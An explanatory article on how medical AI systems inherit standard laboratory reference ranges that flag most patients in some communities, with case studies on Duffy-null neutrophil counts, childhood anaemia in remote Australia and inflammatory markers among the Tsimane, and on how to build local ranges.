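# Calibrating medical AI where standard reference ranges flag almost everyone

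## What a reference range is and how it can flag almost everyone

Medical AI systems use blood tests, breathing tests, scans and health records to estimate who is ill or likely to become ill. Most rely on some standard for a healthy person's results, and much of that standard comes from people in Europe and North America. In some communities, including many remote communities of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia, most patients fall outside it on at least one measure. A system that reports "abnormal" for nearly everyone doesn't help a nurse decide whom to see first. Adapting such a system means changing what it treats as normal and calibrating its predicted risks, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk of a heart attack go on to have one. This is difficult because a result outside the standard range may mean that the range suits other people better, or that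 the patient is ill, as many of their neighbours may be.

### The middle 95% of a healthy sample

The standard is usually a reference interval, or normal range, which holds the middle 95% of results from a group of people judged healthy. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (Timbrell, 2024) recounts that before the 1960s each laboratory worked out its own "normal" from a loosely chosen group of its own patients. At a congress in 1969, Gräsbeck and Saris proposed a stricter method of choosing people by stated criteria of health, measuring them, and keeping the middle 95% of the results. Laboratories still use this method. The usual guideline, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, asks for at least 120 healthy people. Of 120 results, 114 fall inside the interval, three fall below it and three fall above it, so only a few people determine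 each limit.

When results follow a bell curve, the limits lie about two standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread) either side of the average. Otherwise, the laboratory can use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles directly. Both methods place 5% of healthy people outside the range by design. No theory identifies 95% as the right figure. Timbrell cites a proposal to use the 99.9th percentile instead, which would cut the chance of at least one false flag across ten tests from 40% to 1%. The objection is that such an extreme limit needs a very well-chosen sample, because a small or careless one would let real illness pass as normal.

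Deciding who counts as healthy is harder than the statistics. *What's in a number* (Gounden and Moodley, 2025) quotes the guideline's description of health as "a relative condition lacking a universal definition", and some volunteers who feel well have an undiagnosed disease. Recruiting healthy volunteers is also slow and expensive, so most laboratories borrow an interval from a manufacturer or a published study, and many of these intervals describe American or European populations. A borrowed interval reflects the diet, infections, genes and altitude of the people who gave the blood, as well as the characteristics of the machine that measured it.

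### Reference intervals and decision limits

A decision limit is a cut-off that experts set where harm or the benefit of treatment changes, regardless of how many people lie beyond it. The best-known example is the HbA1c cut-off for diabetes: a value of 6.5% or more indicates the disease. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin that has glucose attached, and it reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended this cut-off in *Use of Glycated Haemoglobin (HbA1c) in the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus* (2011) after reviewing studies that plotted HbA1c against retinopathy, which is diabetic damage to the retina. Retinopathy is rare at low HbA1c values and then rises steeply. Researchers first reported this pattern in the Pima, a Native American people, and later found it in Egypt, Japan and the United States. The American Diabetes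 Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) keeps the same limit and calls for a second abnormal result before a doctor diagnoses someone without clear symptoms.

The difference matters most where diabetes is common. *Prevalence and incidence of diabetes among Aboriginal people in remote communities* (Hare, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) linked the records of 21,267 Aboriginal people from 51 health centres in remote communities of Australia's Northern Territory. In 2018/19, 28.6% of adults had diabetes, and 39.5% of those in Central Australia did. If a laboratory set its reference range as the middle 95% of HbA1c results from a random sample of Central Australian adults, the upper limit would be far inside the diabetic range, and most people with diabetes would get a "normal" result. The 6.5% limit would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on how many people exceed it.

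Decision limits also have weaknesses. The point at which retinopathy becomes more common differed somewhat between the studies WHO reviewed, and the American Diabetes Association describes risk as continuous, extending below the prediabetes range. The limits therefore rest partly on convention. According to Gounden and Moodley, an expert panel in 1997 lowered the fasting-glucose limit for diabetes from 7.8 to 7.0 mmol/L but left the limit for the two-hour glucose test at 11.1 because so many large studies had already used it. HbA1c can also be misleading, because malaria and some anaemias distort it, and an inherited variant carried by 11% of Black Americans lowers it by about 0.8 percentage points in men who have the variant. A decision limit set in one community is therefore valid in another only to the extent that the test measures the same thing in both.

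Reference intervals are often laxer than decision limits. In China in 2016, the *Nationwide Multicenter Reference Interval Study for 28 Common Biochemical Analytes in China* found upper reference limits for cholesterol, triglycerides (a blood fat) and uric acid above the corresponding decision limits, so a patient could fall within the interval and still need preventive care. For Canadian children under three, *Reference intervals for hemoglobin and mean corpuscular volume*, published in 2021, reports a lower haemoglobin limit below the 110 g/L threshold WHO uses to define anaemia in young children. The same gap affects automated interpretation. In *Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel*, published in September 2026, flags based on reference intervals missed 70% of the results that formed one recognisable pattern of triglycerides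 and HDL cholesterol, and a single rule from treatment guidelines caught more of them.

### How flags multiply

A healthy person has a 5% chance of being flagged on any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one flag across N tests is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, or 64% for 20 tests. Jørgensen and Lind (2022), in *Blood tests*, apply the formula to order forms in the Capital Region of Denmark, where a general practitioner can request a 25-test profile for dementia with a few clicks. Up to 72% of healthy patients would get at least one abnormal result from that profile, and up to 87% would from a 40-test profile for vague symptoms. Real test results are somewhat correlated, so these figures are upper bounds.

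Patients in clinics are not a healthy sample, and their rates are even higher. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 29.6% of individual results fell outside the standard interval in records from the Israeli health service Clalit, covering people with at least five outpatient measurements of the same substance. In *Frequency of abnormal results in screening laboratory tests and associated interventions* (2025), 595 of 600 patients of emergency psychiatric services had at least one abnormal finding, but staff acted on the findings for only 97. White-cell counts were abnormal in 348 patients and led to action in four, though some of those abnormal results were surely real.

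More healthy people are flagged when their community's healthy average differs from the average behind the range. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a result lies above or below the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The reference interval runs from about −1.96 to +1.96 in these units. If a community's healthy members have the usual spread of results but an average z-score of −1, about 17% of them are flagged instead of 5%, because anyone more than 0.96 standard deviations below the community's average falls under the lower limit. With an average of −2, about 52% are flagged. Lung function in healthy children in the Gambia does not centre on the standard prediction. If the average shifted by one standard deviation on each of 20 independent tests, 98% of healthy people would have at least one flag.

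The same shift hides illness at the high end. In the community with an average of −1, a typical person's result must rise by nearly three standard deviations, rather than the intended two, before it counts as high. If the measure rises during infection, a sick patient's result can fall in the middle of the "normal" range.

### Healthy adults in Ghana and healthy infants in the Western Cape

Two studies show how far the share of healthy people flagged can be from 5%. For *Haematological and Biochemical Reference Values for Healthy Adults in the Middle Belt*, Dosoo, Kayan and colleagues (2012) randomly selected adults aged 18 to 59 from a register of all residents of the Kintampo area of central Ghana. A clinician took each person's history and examined them, and 625 of 691 were judged healthy. The researchers then compared the healthy adults' blood counts with the ranges in the blood analyser's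 manual, which describe a North American population. Depending on the measure, between 13% and 96% of these adults fell outside the range.

| Measure | Manual's range, men / women | Healthy Kintampo adults outside it, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin (g/L) | 135–165 / 120–150 | 37% / 43% |
| White cells (×10⁹/L) | 4.7–9.6 / 4.9–12.3 | 26% / 39% |
| Average red-cell volume (fl) | 83–101 / 84–94 | 24% / 40% |
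| Granulocytes (% of white cells) | 49–74 / 53–79 | 52% / 69% |
| Monocytes (% of white cells) | 3–6 / 2–6 | 96% / 90% |

The monocyte row shows the most extreme mismatch. The median healthy man in Kintampo had 9.5% monocytes, well above the manual's upper limit of 6%. The borrowed range for albumin, a blood protein, worked as the definition predicts, with about 5% of the adults falling outside it. Differences between Ghanaians and Americans don't explain all the mismatch. The manual's range for women's red-cell volume is 84 to 94 fl, but the study quotes another American range of 80 to 100 fl, so a laboratory with a different machine would have flagged fewer women.

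Dosoo and colleagues offered their own intervals as the remedy, but their haemoglobin interval for women, 88 to 144 g/L, very likely includes women with anaemia. They screened participants by history and examination and required no test for malaria or iron deficiency, and a woman with long-standing mild anaemia can feel well enough to pass that screening. Nor does the interval apply across Africa, since they quote a range of 111 to 157 g/L for women in Mbeya, Tanzania. Mbeya is much higher above sea level, which raises haemoglobin, but altitude is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

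Schmidt, Tameris and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of haematology and biochemistry parameters in healthy South African infants*, found the same problem in rural Western Cape. They used screening results from 634 infants aged three to six months whose mothers had volunteered them for two tuberculosis vaccine trials between 2008 and 2012. A clinician had judged each infant healthy, none had been exposed to HIV, and their weights were normal for their age. By the national laboratory service's intervals, 91% had "high" platelets (cells that help blood clot), and over half had red cells that were too small and held too little haemoglobin. The national blood-count intervals came from unpublished 1985 data on white subjects. In 1987, researchers had worked out intervals for Black residents of the Witwatersrand, around Johannesburg, but the laboratory service never adopted them because its computer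 system could not accommodate them.

The study is valuable because its abnormal results probably have different causes. Iron deficiency produces small, pale red cells and high platelets, and Schmidt and colleagues suspected that many of these apparently healthy infants had it in an early form. They had no measurement of iron stores to confirm this, and fewer than 2% of the infants had haemoglobin below the range, so any deficiency was mild. A third of the boys also had high alkaline phosphatase and a third of the girls had low gamma-glutamyl transferase, but nobody had any reason to think that liver disease was widespread among them, so the range was the more likely cause. New intervals drawn from these infants would have corrected the liver results but, if the suspicion about iron is right, hidden the deficiency.

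### What a result means where illness is common

Even when a test's limit is well chosen, its results mean something different in a community where the illness is common. The prevalence of a condition is the share of a population that has it at a given time. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test correctly calls positive, and specificity is the share of well people whom it correctly calls negative. A patient with a result wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right. Both depend on prevalence. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

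| Of 1,000 people | 5% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, test positive | 45 | 450 |
| Ill, test negative | 5 | 50 |
| Well, test positive | 95 | 50 |
| Well, test negative | 855 | 450 |
| Positive predictive value | 45 of 140 = 32% | 450 of 500 = 90% |
| Negative predictive value | 855 of 860 = 99% | 450 of 500 = 90% |

At 5% prevalence, two in three positive results are false alarms, and a negative result is almost conclusive. At 50% prevalence, a positive result is usually right, but one in ten patients with a negative result is ill. A nurse who learned to trust negative results in a city clinic with 5% prevalence will send sick people home where prevalence is 50%, and so will software tuned in that clinic.

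A reference range that doesn't fit the population produces even more false alarms. A reference interval used as a test has a specificity of 95% among people like those in the healthy sample it was based on. In a population whose healthy average differs from that sample's by one standard deviation, the specificity drops to 83%. With that specificity, 90% sensitivity and 5% prevalence, the positive predictive value falls to 22%.

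### How the standard range gets into AI systems

The most direct way for reference ranges to enter a medical AI is as flags in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a system that uses a medical language model to predict diagnoses, deterioration and death among emergency patients. Its prompt marks results outside published reference intervals as "CRITICAL". PRISM also receives the numbers themselves, so in principle it can learn when to give the mark little weight. But it can learn this only from patients for whom the mark is often wrong, and its main training records come from one hospital in Boston.

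Reference ranges can also determine labels, the recorded answers that a model is trained to predict. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models of children's health records in Toronto on 74 prediction tasks. In 44 of them, the model had to predict whether a laboratory result would be high or low against the hospital's own reference ranges. So did 10 of the 13 tasks on adult records from Boston. These labels make sense inside those hospitals, but in a community that the ranges do not fit, a model of this kind could score very well while predicting flags that no clinician needs.

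Personalised systems also rely on standard reference ranges. NORMA, a model that Shah and colleagues built, forecasts a patient's next result from earlier ones, on the principle that each person's results fluctuate around their own stable value, or setpoint. To produce a healthy range, the researchers run the forecast on the assumption that the next result will fall inside the standard population interval. The range differs from patient to patient, but the population interval still defines what counts as healthy.

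An image classifier can learn a norm without a numerical range. Its "normal" class consists of the scans that radiologists at the training hospitals labelled normal, which may not include chest X-rays with faint scars from an old, healed infection. Where many adults have such scars, the classifier will label most of their X-rays abnormal. Radiologists who see the scars every day may stop mentioning them, and a model trained on their reports will then learn to ignore both the scars and any active disease that looks similar.

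Large language models learn the standard range as textbook knowledge. *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes a method that asks a language model to "suggest normal expected values" for a laboratory test in a named region, then uses the answer to look for errors in health records. Naming the region improves on a universal range, but only to the extent that someone has published intervals for that region and the model has learned them. For a remote community that nobody has studied, the model has little to draw on except the standard range.

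### Two opposite errors

Flagging healthy people as ill creates extra work for clinics. *Liver function tests in patients with hypertension in primary care*, a UK cohort study from 2024, estimates that 1,000 liver tests produce 261 false positives, which lead to 496 extra consultations, 26 referrals and 209 further appointments for blood tests. A remote clinic with a few nurses and a visiting doctor cannot handle this extra work. Wrong flags can also exclude people from research. Dosoo and colleagues calculated that the manual's blood-count ranges would have kept up to 53% of potential volunteers in Kintampo out of vaccine and drug trials. Staff who see an alert on every patient also learn to ignore alerts, including correct ones.

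The opposite error is for software to learn that a common illness is normal. This does less immediate harm but can do more over the years, because nobody follows up a result that the software passed. A reference range from the wrong population can cause the same error. Black people tend to have higher vitamin B12 levels than other groups, but most B12 intervals come from white populations, so Timbrell thinks doctors have probably missed B12 deficiency in Black patients.

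Reducing false flags tends to increase missed illness, and vice versa. Widening a range to fit a community removes false flags, but it also removes true ones wherever illness has lowered the community's average. Keeping the standard range preserves the true flags but makes them hard to pick out from the false ones. Avoiding this trade-off requires an external health standard, a definition of a healthy value that does not depend on what is common in the community, such as the HbA1c limit for diabetes. Many measures have no good standard of this kind. For example, the range in the analyser's manual flags a woman in Kintampo with a haemoglobin of 95 g/L, along with 43% of the healthy women there, while the local interval does not flag her. Whether iron tablets would help her depends on her iron stores, which neither range takes into account.

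## Deciding whether the range is wrong or the illness is common

When a standard range flags most of a community, the first step is to find out why. The range should be replaced if it doesn't fit the community, but kept if many people are ill and need treatment. A model can't distinguish these cases from test results alone. For example, a harmless inherited difference and widespread iron deficiency could each lower a town's average haemoglobin by one standard deviation and produce much the same curve.

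### Four checks

Four kinds of evidence from outside the results can separate the two explanations.

| Check | Sign that the range is wrong | Sign that illness is common |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | People outside the range stay as well as their neighbours inside it | People outside the range fall ill or die more often |
| Cause | A known, harmless trait explains the result | A known deficiency, infection or disease explains it |
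| Treatment | Treating the suspected illness leaves the result where it was | The result moves towards the range |
| Healthy neighbours | Local people who pass careful health screening share the result | The result becomes rare once screening removes ill people |

Each check can mislead. The harm check takes years of follow-up, and the conclusion depends on which harm researchers look for, because a test result unrelated to heart disease may still be a sign of infection. The cause check works only if somebody measures the cause in the individual patient, because a trait common in a group doesn't explain the results of members who lack it. A response to treatment is good evidence of illness, but a lack of response may only mean that the treatment was wrong or the patient was reinfected.

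Comparing patients with their healthy neighbours is only as reliable as the screening used to decide who is healthy, and the screening in Kintampo did not test for iron deficiency. A result can be common without being harmless, as untreated skin infection is among children in some remote Australian communities.

### Low neutrophil counts and the Duffy-null blood type

Neutrophils are white blood cells that kill bacteria. Doctors usually call a count below 1.5 × 10⁹ per litre neutropenia. A count below 0.5, called agranulocytosis, can be fatal because it leaves the patient with little defence against infection. Many healthy people of African and Middle Eastern descent have counts near or below 1.5. Doctors used to call this "benign ethnic neutropenia". The newer name, Duffy-null associated neutrophil count, refers to its cause.

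*ACKR1/Duffy‐null genotype testing for clozapine* (Murtough, Stellakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Duffy-null blood type arises. The gene ACKR1 carries the instructions for the Duffy protein, which sits on the surface of red blood cells and several other kinds of cell. A one-letter DNA change, from T to C, in the stretch that switches the gene on removes the site where the protein GATA1 attaches in developing red cells. People who inherit the change from both parents are Duffy-null, meaning they have no Duffy protein on their red cells, although their other tissues still make it. About 80% of people with African ancestry have this blood type, compared with about 25% of people with Middle Eastern ancestry and about 1% of people with European or East Asian ancestry. Malaria probably made the change common, because the parasite *Plasmodium vivax* uses the protein to enter red cells.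 People with only one copy of the change have ordinary neutrophil counts.

Experiments in mice suggest why the low count does little harm. When developing red cells lack the protein, the bone marrow produces neutrophils that leave the blood for the tissues more readily. A blood test counts only circulating neutrophils, so the body's total may be normal even when the count is low.

The harm check supports this. Madkhali (2026), in *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia*, cites a study of 115 children investigated only for a low neutrophil count. Of these, 49 had the Duffy-null form, 29 of them with counts below 0.5, yet they had no more infections over a median of two and a half years. Murtough and colleagues also conclude that people with this form have no higher risk of infection or of agranulocytosis from the drug clozapine. The treatment check doesn't apply, because there is no illness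 to treat.

For the healthy-neighbours check, several groups have measured healthy Duffy-null people separately. In *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts*, Barouqa, Ashfaq and colleagues (2026) searched six years of records at a hospital in Mobile, Alabama, and found 610 Duffy-null adults. After they excluded those with cancer, autoimmune disease, pregnancy, a transplant or medicines that affect white cells, the remaining 122 had a neutrophil interval of 1.01 to 4.34, compared with the laboratory's 1.80 to 7.30. Madkhali found a similar lower limit among Duffy-null blood donors in Jazan, Saudi Arabia, with an interval of 1.14 to 5.29.

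The Alabama sample may still be unrepresentative. Its median count was 1.45, so more than half of these healthy adults fell below 1.5. In the UK Biobank health study, Duffy-null people of Black African or Caribbean ethnicity averaged 2.82, against 4.43 for others of the same ethnicity (*The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection*). Tsiamita, Aiken and colleagues (2025) mention a US group in which only 10% of Duffy-null people were below 1.5 (*Medical haematology trial eligibility and the Duffy null‐associated neutrophil count*). Doctors in Mobile may have tested some patients' blood type because those patients had low counts.

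If a Duffy-null patient's count rises to 6 during a bacterial infection, it is above the Alabama interval but well inside the laboratory's. The Alabama upper limit is a rough estimate from 122 people, with a confidence interval of 2.85 to 5.23.

The share of healthy Duffy-null people whom a laboratory calls neutropenic depends heavily on its lower limit for neutrophils. A study that Barouqa and colleagues cite put the share at 21.7% in the United States, 26.0% in the United Kingdom, 27.9% in Namibia and 50.9% in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi figure is high partly because the laboratory in Jazan set its lower limit at 2.5. Its failure to consider blood type also contributed to the false alarms.

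#### What the false alarms cost

*Incidence of Typical Neutrophil Count With Fy(a-b-) Status Among Hematology Referrals* reports that 50 of 78 people referred to a blood specialist for neutropenia at a US hospital serving many poor patients had the Duffy-null pattern. Their wasted visits cost an average of $374 each. *Systematic Duffy phenotyping reveals high prevalence of Duffy-null genotype among neutropenic patients* (Saiz Sierra, Ferrando Núñez et al., 2026) cites a study in which 63% of African American patients who had a bone marrow biopsy for neutropenia alone were Duffy-null. It also notes that the usual minimum neutrophil counts for entering cancer trials, 1.5 to 2.0, would exclude 20–30% of Duffy-null people.

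The harm is clearest with clozapine, the most effective drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other medicines. It causes agranulocytosis in about 0.4% of patients, so the UK requires regular blood counts under a traffic-light system. Green lets treatment continue, amber means testing twice a week, and red, a neutrophil count below 1.5, means stopping at once. After two red results on consecutive days, the patient goes onto a national database and can restart the drug only outside its licence. The dangers of stopping clozapine can include relapse, hospital admission and suicide. In one study that Murtough and colleagues cite, 33% of Duffy-null patients on clozapine had temporary neutropenia within six months, compared with 6% of the others.

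British clinics already lower the limits by 0.5 for patients with a confirmed Duffy-null count, which brings the red threshold down to 1.0. But diagnosis can be slow, taking an average of 8.8 years at one large London mental health service. The guideline by Murtough and colleagues, published in May 2026, therefore recommends a genetic test for everyone who starts clozapine, for people already on the database and for anyone with an amber or red result. Clinics could apply the lower limits after a Duffy-null result without waiting for a specialist. A patient with a count below 1.0 and a warning sign such as a fever of 38°C would still need a specialist's advice, whatever the genetic result. Murtough and colleagues estimate that the first year of testing would identify 129 Duffy-null people and save about £43,000 to £728,000, depending mainly on the price of the test and the savings from keeping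 a patient on clozapine. The National Health Service does not yet offer the test routinely.

#### Why the adjustment uses blood type and not ethnicity

The guideline offers the test to everyone because self-reported ethnicity is an unreliable guide to who carries the variant. Geography is no more reliable. Madkhali compares surveys of Saudi blood donors in which the Duffy-null share ranges from 26.7% in Al-Jouf in the north to 78.3% in Jazan, and a study of particular tribes in Turaba found 18%. A single "Saudi" range would be wrong for most people in at least one of these places. Even in Jazan, a Duffy-null range applied to everyone would be too low for about one person in five.

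Between January 2024 and April 2025, Saiz Sierra and colleagues tested the blood type of 269 people in Spain with neutrophil counts below 1.5 whose doctors suspected the Duffy-null form from their family origins. Of these, 233 were Duffy-null. The other 36 had almost identical counts (the median for every blood type was between 1.06 and 1.13), but several had autoimmune disease, an underactive thyroid, a viral infection or a reaction to a drug. A doctor who assumed they were Duffy-null could have missed these illnesses. Country of origin would also have misled doctors, since 8 of the 46 patients from Morocco were not Duffy-null and needed further investigation, while 26 of the 36 from Spain were Duffy-null.

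Software can apply the adjustment only if it can read the patient's blood type in the record. The coding system used in British health records has a code for the Duffy-null blood type but none for the genetic result, so Murtough and colleagues suggest entering the genetic result as free text until codes exist. A model that reads only coded fields would miss it and keep flagging the patient. Barouqa and colleagues propose that laboratories print the Duffy-null interval alongside the standard one for patients confirmed to have that blood type. This would also keep the original flag visible to anyone who doubted the adjustment.

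### Low haemoglobin in young children in remote Australia

Anaemia is defined by a low level of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in red blood cells. *Anemia in disadvantaged children aged under five years* (Mitchinson, Strobel and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of 2,287 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children aged 6 to 59 months at 109 Australian health centres between 2012 and 2014. More than 80% of the children lived in remote areas. Of the 1,472 whose haemoglobin had been measured in the previous year, 30.7% were below their state or territory's cut-off, which was 100, 105 or 110 g/L depending on the child's age. The figure in remote areas was 30.2%. Such cut-offs should flag about 5% of healthy children, so either they are wrong for these children or many of the children are anaemic.

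It was reasonable to suspect the cut-offs. According to *Haemoglobin thresholds to define anaemia in a national sample of healthy children*, a study from India, WHO first proposed them in 1968 from five studies of mostly white adults in North America and Europe. When WHO reviewed them for its *Guideline on haemoglobin cutoffs to define anaemia in individuals and populations* (2024), its experts would have preferred to set each cut-off at the point where harm begins, but they had too little evidence for most age groups. They used the fifth percentile of healthy people instead, so 5% of healthy people still count as anaemic. For children, they changed only the cut-off for ages 6 to 23 months, lowering it from 110 to 105 g/L.

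The new figures come from a large version of the healthy-neighbours check. *Haemoglobin thresholds to define anaemia from age 6 months to 65 years* (Braat, Fielding and colleagues, 2024) combined health surveys and studies from eight countries and removed everyone with signs of iron deficiency, inflammation or another condition that lowers haemoglobin. This excluded 79% of the children aged 6 to 23 months and nearly 88% of adults. Among the remaining children, the fifth percentile was 104.4 g/L at 6 to 23 months and 110.2 g/L at 24 to 59 months, and the thresholds were similar across populations. The youngest group included infants from a trial in Bangladesh who had received iron. None of the data on children under five came from Australia.

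Addo, Yu and colleagues (2021) ran the same check on surveys from 25 countries in *Evaluation of Hemoglobin Cutoff Levels to Define Anemia Among Healthy Individuals* and reached a different answer. They excluded people with iron or vitamin A deficiency, inflammation or known malaria. Among the remaining children under five, the fifth percentile of hemoglobin ranged from 79.0 g/L in Pakistan to 112.3 g/L in the United States, with a pooled value of 96.5 g/L. The Indian study's cut-offs were also lower than WHO's, usually by 10 to 20 g/L.

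The estimated rate of anaemia in remote Australia depends on which cut-off is used. The children in the 2012–14 audit had an average haemoglobin of 113.1 g/L with a standard deviation of 11.1. If their results follow a bell curve, only about 7% would fall below 96.5 g/L, slightly more than the 5% expected in a healthy group. The share is much larger by WHO's cut-offs. Of the 576 children aged 6 to 23 months in the audit, 20% were below 100 g/L and 48% were below 110 g/L, so between 20% and 48% were below the new cut-off of 105 g/L. Among children aged 24 to 59 months, 22% were below their cut-off of 110 g/L.

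Braat and colleagues attribute the gap to hidden illness. Haemoglobin can stay low for weeks or months after an infection, when the blood markers of inflammation have already returned to normal. In places where children are often ill, a study that relies on a single blood sample therefore counts some recently ill children as healthy, which lowers the healthy group's fifth percentile. WHO left the lower-income surveys out of its analysis for this reason. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it with the kind of study Braat and colleagues say these places need, one that recruits children and applies strict health criteria from the start.

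#### Ancestry and haemoglobin

WHO's 2024 guideline advises against adjusting haemoglobin for ancestry, ethnicity or race when diagnosing anaemia in populations, because the evidence is insufficient and such an adjustment would be difficult to apply. Earlier WHO documents had leaned towards adjustment. One from 2001 stated that a criterion 10 g/L lower would screen people of African descent equally well, and one from 2017 mentioned proposals to subtract 6 to 10 g/L. The 2024 guideline still acknowledges that studies have found an average difference of about 10 g/L between Black and White people.

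Checking the cause gives a different result for haemoglobin than for neutrophils. Braat and colleagues searched three large genetic studies for a common, harmless variant that lowers haemoglobin in one ancestry, as the Duffy-null variant lowers neutrophil counts, but found none. The two variants with a sizeable effect in people of African ancestry lie beside the genes for alpha-thalassaemia, an inherited shortage of one of haemoglobin's building blocks, and Braat and colleagues want a diagnosis of anaemia to detect such conditions. Whether mild forms should count as anaemia is partly a matter of judgement, because people who carry one usually feel well and iron tablets won't raise their haemoglobin. There is a similar dispute about ancestry in equations for lung function.

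WHO adjusts its haemoglobin cut-offs for altitude and smoking. The cut-off for a child living at 1,000 to 1,499 metres is 8 g/L higher than for a child near sea level, and smoking adds 3 to 6 g/L. WHO makes no adjustment for infection or inflammation, even where malaria is widespread, because these cause anaemia, and a lower cut-off would classify some of the people affected as normal.

#### What treatment can settle

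Iron deficiency is the most important cause of anaemia in young children, and iron treats it. Mitchinson and colleagues note that it is associated with lasting deficits in cognitive development, especially in the youngest infants, so the harm check also suggests that the illness is common. However, they had no measurements of iron stores, and the clinics took blood from a heel or finger. WHO recommends blood from a vein, because results from the two sources differ by an amount that researchers have not established.

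Giving iron and measuring again would help show whether a particular child was deficient, but clinics in the audit often did not do both. Of the 452 children below their local cut-off, 56% were prescribed iron and 48.5% had another haemoglobin test within two months. In clinics that had taken part in at least three rounds of quality improvement, 26% of children were below the cut-off, compared with 38% in clinics in their first round. The difference held after Mitchinson and colleagues adjusted for age, location and other factors. Better care may have reduced the anaemia, though clinics that stay in such a programme may differ in other ways. The evidence favours keeping the standard cut-off, treating the children below it and recording the second result.

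Software also needs a record of which cut-off produced an old diagnosis. A one-year-old with a haemoglobin of 107 g/L met WHO's definition of anaemia in 2023 but does not meet the current one. A model whose training labels mix the two definitions would learn the change in definition as if it were a change in health. *Getting back on track to meet global anaemia reduction targets*, a report by a *Lancet Haematology* commission, still uses the old definition for its main estimates because there are no global figures for the new one yet.

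### Raised inflammatory markers among the Tsimane

The Tsimane, about 17,000 people who live mainly by farming and foraging in the Bolivian Amazon, are a harder case. Their blood shows more inflammation than is normal by Western clinical standards. Markers of inflammation include C-reactive protein (CRP), which the liver releases during infection or injury, and cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another. In industrialised countries, many of these markers rise with age, which researchers call "inflammaging", and people with higher levels have more heart disease, diabetes and kidney disease. A model trained on people in those countries would rate many Tsimane adults as high risk.

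Franck, Tanner and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniversality of inflammaging across human populations*, tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere, using data on 1,041 people in Tuscany, 941 in Singapore, 536 Tsimane and 358 Orang Asli, the Indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia. They looked for a group of markers that rise and fall together in the Italian data and scored each person on their combined level. They then calculated the same score in the other populations and checked whether it rose with age and was associated with disease.

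| Population | Similarity of the marker pattern to Italy's (1 = identical) | Rise in score per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | – | 0.04 |
| Singapore | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Tsimane | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| Orang Asli | −0.15 | 0.01 |

In Italy and Singapore, each extra point on the score was associated with roughly five times the odds of chronic kidney disease. With the eight markers available for the Tsimane, each point was still associated with 2.8 times the odds in Italy, but there was no such link among the Tsimane. *Inflammation and Infection Do Not Promote Arterial Aging* (Gurven, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) also found no link between inflammation and the ageing of arteries among the Tsimane.

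On the harm check, the markers do not seem to predict the diseases of old age among the Tsimane as they do in Europe. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because heart disease and diabetes are rare among the Tsimane. The sample contained only two people with diabetes, too few for Franck and colleagues to include the disease in their analysis. They measured everyone's health only once, the laboratories used different methods, and the Tsimane and Orang Asli data covered eight of the nineteen markers. The kidney result is also uncertain. The standard formula classified 53% of the Tsimane sample as having kidney disease, but Franck and colleagues suspect that the formula may not suit them, so that figure needs the four checks too.

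The markers do track other harm. About two-thirds of the Tsimane have an intestinal parasite, and 20–30% have a respiratory infection at any given time. In both Indigenous groups, people with high white-cell counts, a general sign of infection, tended to have higher scores. *Female reproductive status and ecological conditions impact the magnitude of sex differences*, published in May 2026, describes how infection causes much illness and death among the Tsimane at every age, and how fighting it slows children's growth. The raised markers therefore have a known and harmful cause, although some parasitic worms may dampen other kinds of inflammation.

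The treatment and healthy-neighbours checks remain undecided. The comparison did not include treating infections and remeasuring the markers, and reinfection would make such a trial hard to interpret. Healthy neighbours are also hard to find, because 86% of the Tsimane have a high count of eosinophils, white cells that respond to parasitic worms. A sample of uninfected people would be small and probably unusual in other ways.

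The right approach depends on what a system uses CRP for. A heart-risk model from Europe should not raise a Tsimane patient's estimated risk because of high CRP without local evidence that CRP predicts heart disease. A system that looks for serious infection still needs CRP, but it may need a higher limit because mild infections are so common, and someone would have to test that limit against patients who became seriously ill. Either choice may also become outdated. *Urbanization, environment, and inflammaging*, published in March 2026, describes inflammatory patterns that appear in some non-industrialised communities only as their ways of life change.

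The Tsimane result is also weak evidence about remote communities in Australia's Northern Territory, where diabetes is far more common. Where both infection and chronic disease are common, a raised marker could come from either, and its link with heart and kidney disease needs to be checked locally.

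## Building a local reference range where many people are ill

If the checks show that the standard range does not fit healthy local people, the clinic needs another one. Where illness is common, the hard part is keeping ill people out of the group used to set the new range. A laboratory can build a range directly, from healthy recruits, or indirectly, by estimating which part of its existing results came from healthy people.

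### Recruiting healthy people

Even the usual minimum of 120 healthy people gives only a rough estimate of the reference range. In *refineR*, Ammer, Schützenmeister and colleagues (2021) simulated the direct method for six common blood tests by drawing healthy results at random from a known distribution. The share of estimated limits that fell within the error allowed by European specifications for the test was 67% with 120 people and 90% with 400.

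Finding 120 healthy people is hard where many people are ill. In the largest lung-function study of First Nations Australians, described below, only 30% of the adults tested counted as healthy. At that rate, a laboratory must screen 400 adults to find 120 healthy ones, or 800 if men and women need separate ranges. The 51 remote health centres in the Northern Territory diabetes study had an average of about 420 Aboriginal patients each, so a single community will rarely have enough people. Pooling several communities helps only if their healthy members have similar results.

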